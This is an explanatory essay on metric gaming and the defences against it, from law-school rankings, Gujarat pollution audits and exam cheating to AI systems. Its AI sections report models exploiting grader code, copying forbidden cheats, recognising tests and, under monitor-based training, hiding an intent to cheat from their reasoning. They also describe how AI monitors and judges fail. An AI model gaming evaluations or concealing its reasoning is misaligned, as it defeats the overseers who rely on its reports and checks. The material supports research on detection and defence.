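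This cannot explain lower rates on impossible tasks, where even the best model has no honest way to pass. Changes in training probably contributed to those lower rates. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points to two related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On a tool-use benchmark, V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning (training that rewards attempts that score well), used them in 13.9%. If one kind of training can raise the rate that much in closely related models, another kind could lower it. But the extra training may also have made R1-Zero better at finding exploits, so the comparison does not show how much of the increase came from a greater inclination to use them.

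The third possible reason is that models recognise the test. According to Digital Applied, Anthropic found signs that a model had recognised it was being graded, without mentioning it, in about 24% of training episodes in programming environments where exploiting the grader was a particular risk. This could raise or lower the rate. Exploiting a grader requires some information about it, but a model that recognises a test of honesty may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Impossible programming problems have been public since 2025, so later models may also have been trained on them or similar ones.

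Good test results therefore leave some doubt about behaviour elsewhere. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had previously discussed the change in its August 2026 risk report.

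### Is a model trained on a flawed reward an adversary?

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent responds to the decision-maker's rule while pursuing aims that differ from the decision-maker's. An AI model's aims come largely from rewards its developer chose, so it is less obviously an opponent than a fish seller who already wanted to sell hake before it was banned.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) explains hollow code, which passes automatic checks but does no useful work, without assuming an adversary. It classes such code as extremal Goodhart, because optimisation has pushed the metric to a point where a high score goes with bad work. Pan and colleagues' car fits the same description. Training kept whatever raised the average speed, and the agent did not need to represent what its designers wanted or that it was being judged by speed.

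The case for calling o3 an adversary is stronger. METR points out that a model receives no reward for its score in an evaluation. If it exploits the scoring code anyway, it has probably learned in training to pursue high scores, and it does so at the user's expense. METR also showed o3 a plan to cheat that o3 had written and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention. o3 answered "no" every time. It could therefore distinguish getting a high score from doing what the user intended when asked, but this may not show that it did so while planning.

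Some cheating may instead come from a mistake about what the decision-maker wants. Vaid's agents often cited earlier acceptances as a reason to copy a cheat, as if those acceptances meant it was allowed. A model's stated reasons can differ from the real causes of its behaviour, but the effect of changing the labels supports this interpretation. Even so, every agent had instructions that forbade the cheat. An employee who knowingly breaks a rule because colleagues got away with it has still put something else ahead of the employer's wishes.

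Under the definition given at the start, a model can be an adversary without malice or conscious intent if it adapts to the scoring method and keeps cheating after someone has clearly told it what they want. By this standard, o3 was an adversary on some of METR's tasks, as were most of the GPT agents that saw an accepted cheat. Opus 5.5 was not an adversary in Vaid's experiments. The label describes how a model behaves in a particular setting, so training on a flawed reward does not by itself make a model an adversary.

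### Is there a curve?

Nobody seems to have estimated a general curve of manipulation against capability. Several studies have plotted one against the other, but they measured different things, and their trends point in different directions. Pan and colleagues measured how far a simulated goal fell as small agents grew, Zhong and colleagues counted successful cheats on impossible tasks, and *SpecBench* compared results on visible and hidden tests.

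Most of these plots compare finished models from several companies, which differ in training as well as capability. *EvalSafetyGap* does not infer a general effect of scale from such comparisons. It recommends that researchers report how many independent runs they made, how they decided what counted as an exploit, whether models could inspect the tests or scoring code, and whether the behaviour continued after the loophole was closed.

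*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. It varied model size under fixed reward designs and found that larger models hacked less. Even with the better reward and clean data, though, its largest model, with 32 billion parameters, had a hacking rate of 11.9%. These results cover one kind of training and one measure of capability, so they may not apply to models that other developers have trained to be honest.

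To draw a more general curve, a researcher would have to train models of several sizes in the same way and give them the same instructions, tools, number of attempts and reward for success. The tasks would need separate versions to measure ability and inclination. The first would ask the model to find a loophole, and the second would reveal a loophole and forbid its use. The researcher would also have to count both failed and successful attempts, and include both impossible tasks and tasks that every model could solve honestly, since a model may cheat only when honest work fails.

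## What reduces manipulation, and at what cost?

The earlier model of a shop buying links gives a simple way to sort the defences. The shop gains β = £2 for each link, and its gaming cost c is £0.10, so it buys 20. Now suppose that links affect the ranking only with probability s, and that the search engine catches each bought link with probability p and imposes a penalty F. The shop then buys

m = (s·β − p·F) / c

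links. Four different changes would each cut its purchases from 20 to 10. The search engine could halve the reward to £1, double the gaming cost to £0.20, make it a coin toss whether links count at all, or catch one bought link in twenty and charge £20 for it.

Halving the reward also halves what an honest shop gains from making a page useful enough to earn links. Catching bought links doesn't reduce that gain, but the search engine will sometimes penalise a shop that bought none.

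### Secrecy and random rules

The magazine U.S. News used to rank American law schools by a published formula, which gave 40% of the weight to reputation, 25% to selectivity, 20% to graduates' jobs and 15% to resources. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) reports that schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median entrance scores and created make-work jobs for their own graduates. In 2010 the magazine said it would stop fully disclosing its method. Jeremy Bentham defended the same idea in 1830, arguing that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they could not know which part the examiners would test.

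Edward Lazear showed in 2006, in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, that keeping exam topics secret gets only some pupils to study the whole subject. Suppose an exam covers 40 of a subject's 100 topics, and a pupil will spend up to three hours learning a topic she knows will be tested. If the school announces the 40 topics, she learns those and ignores the rest. If it keeps them secret, each topic has a 40% chance of coming up, so she will spend at most 1.2 hours on it. A quick pupil who needs one hour per topic will learn all 100. A slow pupil who needs two hours will learn none, although she would have learned the 40 if the school had announced them.

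In this example, keeping the exam topics secret produces more learning on average only if more than 40% of the pupils are quick. Lazear advises announcing the topics when learning is hard or the reward is small, and hiding them otherwise. The all-or-nothing result depends on every topic being equally hard. Real pupils find some topics easy and would learn those anyway, so secrecy would discourage them less.

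Ederer and colleagues analyse a deliberately random rule. An employee has two tasks, and only she knows which is easier for her. Suppose she can produce 1.1 units an hour on the first or 1 unit an hour on the second. If both pay £2 a unit, she earns £22 for ten hours on the first task and £21 if she splits the time evenly, so she neglects the second.

Now suppose that after she has finished, a coin toss decides which task pays £3 a unit and which pays £1. Ten hours on the first task earn either £33 or £11, while an even split earns £21.50 or £20.50. Splitting her time still costs her £1 on average, but it removes almost all the risk, so an employee who dislikes risk will do both tasks.

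Random rules make the employee's pay riskier, so the employer has to offer higher wages. Ederer and colleagues prove that an open scheme is better if the employer knows as much as the employee, if the employee is not very averse to risk, or if the employer does not greatly need both tasks. Random rules work best when the employee only slightly prefers one task, or when she strongly dislikes risk and the employer can measure her output precisely.

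These are theoretical results. The best practical evidence for randomness comes from the Chilean fish markets, where irregular inspections worked better than those on a fixed schedule. The best practical evidence for secrecy is the phone experiment in Nairobi.

Secrecy also weakens over time. Manheim points out that people can work out a hidden metric by watching who gets rewarded, and that managers who are judged by the results have a reason to reveal it. A secret metric therefore works best if the decision-maker uses it once and then replaces it. A related method is to choose the metric, or its weights, after everyone has acted. The decision-maker can then ignore any measure that people have clearly gamed, but may also be tempted to pick whichever one favours a friend.

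### The right to an explanation

In Europe, people who lose a loan or a job because of a score may have a legal right to know why. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the scoring company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator has to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

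This kind of explanation is close to what the Kenyan participants saw when they were shown how much each change in behaviour would earn them. How much harm it does depends on what the score measures. If a borrower learns that a missed payment lowered his score, he can do little except pay on time in future, which is what the lender wants, but if he learns that evening texts lowered it, he can stop sending them the same day. A lender that has to explain its decisions therefore has good reason to prefer features that are hard to fake, or a formula that accounts for manipulation from the start.

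### Changing who pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives some of the best evidence on any defence against manipulation, because the researchers measured both the pollution that auditors reported and the actual pollution. Since 1996 the state had required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report, but the pollution regulator thought the reports were useless and barely read them.

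In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the audit system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | A random draw |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
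| Independent rechecks | None that auditors knew of | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

The usual fee was too low to pay for proper measurements, which suggests that some auditors did not take them. In the reformed system, technicians from engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

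Near the end of the second year, the researchers also rechecked some factories in the usual system without warning the auditors. At these factories, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that pollution was within the limit, and many of them were just below it. The reform cut this figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

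Pollution itself fell by 0.21 standard deviations, according to a survey taken about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

The reform changed several terms of the model at once. It removed the auditor's reward for pleasing the factory, raised the chance of detection, and added a penalty for inaccuracy. Duflo and colleagues could not separate these effects, though they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. The higher fee alone is unlikely to explain the result, because they estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor 26,000 rupees more per audit, while the average payment rose by only 21,000.

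The researchers raised the money for the central fund, so a permanent scheme would need a fee or a tax, as well as officials who would not sell places in the random draw. It is also uncertain how well the method would work for company accounts, because a technician can take another reading from the same chimney, but a second accountant who disagrees about future bad debts may be no closer to the truth.

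### Exams that are harder to predict or copy

Test designers reuse question types partly to keep scores comparable from year to year, which makes coaching easier. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) gives an example from a preparation book for a Massachusetts exam. Questions on Pythagoras' theorem usually had whole-number answers, so the book advised pupils to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil could then find the missing side of a triangle without understanding the theorem.

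They describe the problem with two sets of weights. If the score ζ depends on a pupil's performance π on many small elements, the test weight of element i is

λᵢ = ∂ζ/∂πᵢ

which is how much the score rises when the pupil gets slightly better at that element. Its inference weight is how much it matters to the people who use the score. Memorising the two ratios has a positive test weight and an inference weight of zero. Many important skills have the opposite problem, because the test never asks about them. Coaching raises performance where the test weight is high, whatever the inference weight.

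One proposed solution is to put "audit items" into the real exam. Some would cover parts of the subject that the exam usually leaves out, and others would test familiar material in an unfamiliar style, such as a triangle whose sides are not whole numbers. Suppose pupils used to get 60% on both ordinary and audit items, and now get 80% on the ordinary ones and 65% on the audit ones. Most of the 20-point gain is probably score inflation. Comparing the change over time matters because the audit items might simply be harder. Putting them in the real exam also gives pupils the same reason to try on every question, which a separate test does not.

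Audit items mainly help detect coaching, but they also give teachers less reason to coach if designers keep changing the items. The first three trials, in mathematics, had mixed results. In many comparisons, the gap between scores on ordinary and audit items was larger where earlier research would predict more coaching, for example among pupils who had narrowly missed the "proficient" mark the year before. Other comparisons found no such pattern. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), part of a handbook for testing specialists, still says that evidence collected when little depends on a test is not enough to justify using that test to judge schools.

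Cheating in Indonesia was cruder, with pupils copying from each other and teachers supplying answers or correcting them before marking. To curb this, the government increased the number of versions of the question booklet in each room from two to five in 2011 and to 20 in 2013. In 2015 its software still flagged a third of junior secondary schools for suspicious answers.

That year it also began moving the exam to computers. A server drew each pupil's questions from a bank of 30,000 per subject, so neighbours had different questions and nobody could obtain the answers beforehand. The computer marked the exam immediately, so teachers had nothing to correct. By 2019, 78% of junior secondary schools had switched.

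Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues (2024), in *Using technology to prevent fraud in high stakes national school examinations*, compared schools that switched to computer-based exams in different years. Average school scores fell by 6.3 points out of 100, or half a standard deviation, in the first year after the switch. The researchers did not choose the schools at random, and pupils might have scored lower because they were not used to computers. But the fall was much larger in schools the software had flagged, and it was about the same whether or not a school had its own computer room. Less cheating is therefore the better explanation.

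The switch to computer exams also affected schools that still used paper. For every 10 percentage points that computer exams spread in a district, those schools' "integrity index", a measure of how normal their answers looked, rose by about one point out of 100. This may be because honest behaviour spreads locally, as tricks do.

The yearly cost of running the exam fell from $9.2 million to $2.4 million, although schools first needed computers and internet connections. The exam became a better metric, but Berkhout and colleagues found no sign that pupils learned more in the first three years after they could no longer cheat.

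Stricter supervision can also hurt people who benefited from cheating. Oana Borcan, Mikael Lindahl and Andreea Mitrut found in 2017 that cameras and credible punishments reduced cheating in Romania's school-leaving exam, but widened the gap in scores between poor pupils and others. They also lowered poor pupils' chances of entering an elite university. The new scores were presumably more accurate, which would mean that cheating had partly hidden an existing gap.

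### "Tutor-proof" tests

English grammar schools select pupils with an entrance exam called the 11-plus, and many parents pay for tutors. A survey in one Kent town found that 45% of candidates had used a tutor. Buckinghamshire introduced a new exam in 2013 and Kent did the same in 2014, both intended to be harder to coach for.

The results were disappointing. The Education Policy Institute's *The 11-plus and access to grammar schools* reports that the pass rate for state-school pupils in Buckinghamshire fell from 23% to 20% when the new exam arrived and was 21% three years later. Over those three years, the rate for privately educated pupils rose from 53% to 63%. Only 10 of 276 pupils from families poor enough to qualify for free school meals passed in the first year. In Kent, the number of privately educated pupils who passed fell by just 1%.

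These figures do not measure coaching directly, because they do not separate tutored pupils from untutored ones, and private schools may have taught the tested subjects better. Still, if tutoring had been the main reason for the gap and the exam had made it ineffective, the gap should have narrowed. The exam's supplier, a centre at Durham University, refused to release pilot data that might have settled the question, according to Schools Week's *Campaigners question 1m tutor proof 11 plus tests*. The centre also withdrew advertising that claimed the exam measured "natural" ability. Buckinghamshire went back to its previous supplier in 2018.

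It may have been impossible to design an exam that tutoring could not affect. Unfamiliar questions can stop a tutor from drilling question types, but the tutor can still teach vocabulary and arithmetic, and the pupil will then know more. That is improvement rather than gaming if the school wants children who know more, but if it wants to measure talent apart from teaching, all teaching distorts the score. EPI doubts that any exam can separate the two.

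### Several metrics at once

Campbell hoped that several imperfect indicators would be harder to corrupt than one. Ridgway doubted it, worrying that people who are judged on several numbers without stated weights have to guess which matter, and that a single weighted total pulls them in different directions.

The model of the shop suggests when each of them is right. Suppose the search engine averages n metrics, and the shop needs a separate trick for each. A trick now earns only β/n per unit, so the shop raises each metric, and therefore the average, by

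β / (n·c)

The shop gains 20 points from manipulation when there is one metric and 5 when there are four. Improving the page raises all four metrics, so the reward for doing that does not shrink. But if a single trick raises all four for the same cost as raising one, the shop still gains 20 points and the extra metrics make no difference.

Manheim argues that testing more subjects does not help if pupils cheat in all of them, and that it takes time away from teaching. Extra metrics do help when a decision-maker has ignored something important. If only reading and arithmetic count, art has a weight of zero, and even a rough measure such as hours of art lessons can discourage a school from dropping it.

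The law schools had four groups of indicators and found ways to improve several of them separately. A single indicator might have produced worse behaviour, but nobody ran that comparison, so the evidence that multiple metrics reduce manipulation is mostly theoretical.

### Lower stakes and rewards for rank

In the models, the most reliable way to reduce gaming is to reduce the reward, but some rewards also produce the effort they were meant to encourage. The Indian teachers who taught more when offered a bonus would presumably have taught less for a smaller one.

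A decision-maker can reward anyone who reaches an adequate standard and offer nothing for going further. This removes the pressure to reach extreme scores but creates a threshold, and results then bunch around it. Manheim mentions that some airlines came to treat a legal limit on crews' working hours as a target.

In *Pay for Percentile*, Barlevy and Neal (2012) propose paying teachers according to their pupils' ranks. The education authority compares each pupil with pupils elsewhere who started the year at a similar level. If a pupil finishes ahead of 70% of this group, her teacher earns 70 points, and the teacher's pay depends on the total across her pupils. Weak pupils can earn their teacher as many points as strong ones, and there is no pass mark to make a few pupils worth more to the teacher than the rest.

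Using ranks protects against gaming mainly because this year's scores don't have to be comparable with last year's. The authority can therefore set a completely new kind of exam each time, so teachers cannot prepare for a familiar form. Barlevy and Neal suggest a separate, no-stakes test to find out whether pupils overall are learning more. Their scheme would not stop a teacher from altering answers, and ranks alone would not prevent a race in which every teacher drills test technique and nobody moves ahead.

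Trials have produced conflicting results. *Pay by Design* compared three payment schemes in 216 schools in western China and found that paying for percentiles raised achievement more than paying for average scores or average gains, and helped pupils throughout the class. *The impact of pay-for-percentile incentive on low-achieving students in rural China* tested a version with larger rewards for progress by weak pupils. Scores rose by 0.10 standard deviations on average and by 0.15 among weak pupils.

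*Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, 2023) compared percentile pay in Tanzania with a simpler scheme that paid teachers for each pupil who reached certain levels of skill. Both raised scores across the range of ability. Twaweza, the organisation that ran the schemes, says the simpler one was at least as effective. This may be because its several levels put some threshold within reach of most pupils, and because teachers could understand it more easily. All three trials show how far scores rose, which is weaker evidence about whether percentile pay discourages coaching.

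### The burden on honest agents

If agents inflate their scores, the decision-maker can raise the pass mark, like the school in the earlier example that asked for 149 books in order to admit families who really had 100. In 2019 Smitha Milli, John Miller, Anca Dragan and Moritz Hardt asked what such a correction does to the people who deserved to pass. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, they define the social burden of a rule as

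burden = E[lowest cost of being accepted | the applicant is qualified]

A family that owns 100 books spends nothing when the mark is 100, but has to spend £490 when it is 149. A family with 120 books has to spend £290 to reach the higher mark. Milli and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, making a rule more accurate against gaming in this way never reduces the burden and generally increases it.

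The burden is also unequal. Suppose £10 matters twice as much to a poor family as to other families. A poor family will then buy at most 24 books to get a place, so one that owns 100 to 124 books gives up even though it is fully qualified. In a simulation using American credit scores, stricter thresholds placed a larger burden on creditworthy black borrowers than on creditworthy white ones.

The size of the burden depends on how honest people can respond. Here every extra book is wasted money. If applicants prepared by studying, some of their effort would produce real knowledge, and calling all of it a burden would overstate the harm. Other defences also burden honest people, since independent audits cost money and exam supervision treats every pupil as a suspect. But a decision-maker can see an auditor's bill, while the money applicants spend to meet a higher pass mark does not appear in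 anyone's budget.

### When the agent or the judge is an AI system

Developers can test defences quickly because an AI system's instructions and surroundings are much easier to change than a country's schools. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues tried several defences on models from 2025. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but the models also did worse on problems they could have solved honestly. Giving the models read-only access to the tests preserved more of their honest performance but prevented only some kinds of cheating.

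Another defence was to let models stop and report that a problem was faulty. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option made less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. It gives models an acceptable alternative to cheating, but makes cheating no harder to do and no easier to detect. A teacher with an unreachable target may not have such an alternative.

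Developers also use one AI system to watch another. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had a model read what another model wrote while working on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of certain cheats when it could see the written reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. The researchers then used the monitor in training to penalise reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the monitored model still cheated but its reasoning no longer showed it. A developer who wants the monitor to remain useful may therefore have to avoid rewarding models for passing its checks.

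Monitors also do worse on complicated work. Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on larger software tasks. *EvilGenie* found that an AI judge recognised clear cases very well and that adding hidden tests helped only slightly.

False alarms are a problem even for an accurate monitor if cheating is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 submissions are cheats, and a monitor catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the honest ones. It will flag 190 cheats and 196 honest submissions, so about half the accusations will be wrong.

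AI judges can also be manipulated. In 2025 Yulai Zhao and colleagues reported that some models used to mark answers accepted replies with no real content. They trained a new judge on examples of such replies, labelled as wrong, and it accepted almost none. This is good evidence that developers can repair known weaknesses, but weaker evidence that the new judge would resist other attacks, because the researchers chose the attacks in advance.

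Punishment had only a limited effect on the AI agents in Vaid's 2026 experiments. Most of the agents still copied a cheat that had led to a penalty.

### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it changes | Best evidence | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret formula | Information | Disclosure raised error by 23% in Nairobi | Conflicts with explanation, and wears off |
| Irregular inspections | Information | Hake sales fell 19 points, against 6 on a fixed schedule | Agents still learn what inspectors miss |
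| Independent, rechecked auditors | Reward and detection | Duflo and colleagues: 80% fewer false passes, less pollution | Higher fees, and a regulator must act |
| Audit items in exams | Detection | Mixed results in three trials | Designers must keep writing new questions |
| Computer-drawn exams | Gaming cost and information | Berkhout and colleagues: scores fell 0.5 standard deviations | Equipment, and no sign of more learning |
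| Several metrics | Reward for each trick | Mostly theory | Fails if one trick moves them all |
| Pay by rank | Information | Better than simpler schemes in China, no better in Tanzania | Harder to understand |
| Higher pass mark | Who can profit by gaming | Theory and simulation | Qualified people pay more or give up |
| AI monitors | Detection | 95% of certain cheats caught, 60% without the reasoning | Training against the monitor can blind it |

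The evidence is strongest for independent measurement because the Gujarat researchers assigned it at random and measured the goal itself. Most of the other studies show only that the metric became more accurate or that suspicious scores fell.

The table can also mislead because it treats each defence separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform needed each other. Higher fees would have achieved little without rechecks, because a factory could still have paid the auditor privately for a good report. Rechecks would have been weak if factories had still chosen their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still have been valuable. Random assignment would have failed if the fee had not covered the cost of measurement.

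Blocking one method of manipulation can also push agents towards another, as may have happened after 2002, when companies turned from manipulating accounting estimates to cutting real spending. Manheim recommends that designers try to game a metric themselves before introducing it, and set dates to check how people have responded. These steps cost less than most of the defences in the table, but designers will not think of everything that thousands of agents will try.

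Detection without punishment may change little. From 2015, Indonesia's education ministry told district governments how suspicious each school's answers were but did not punish anyone. A year later, the integrity index had changed by less than 10 points at 74% of schools. In terms of the formula at the start of this section, the ministry raised p but left F at zero.
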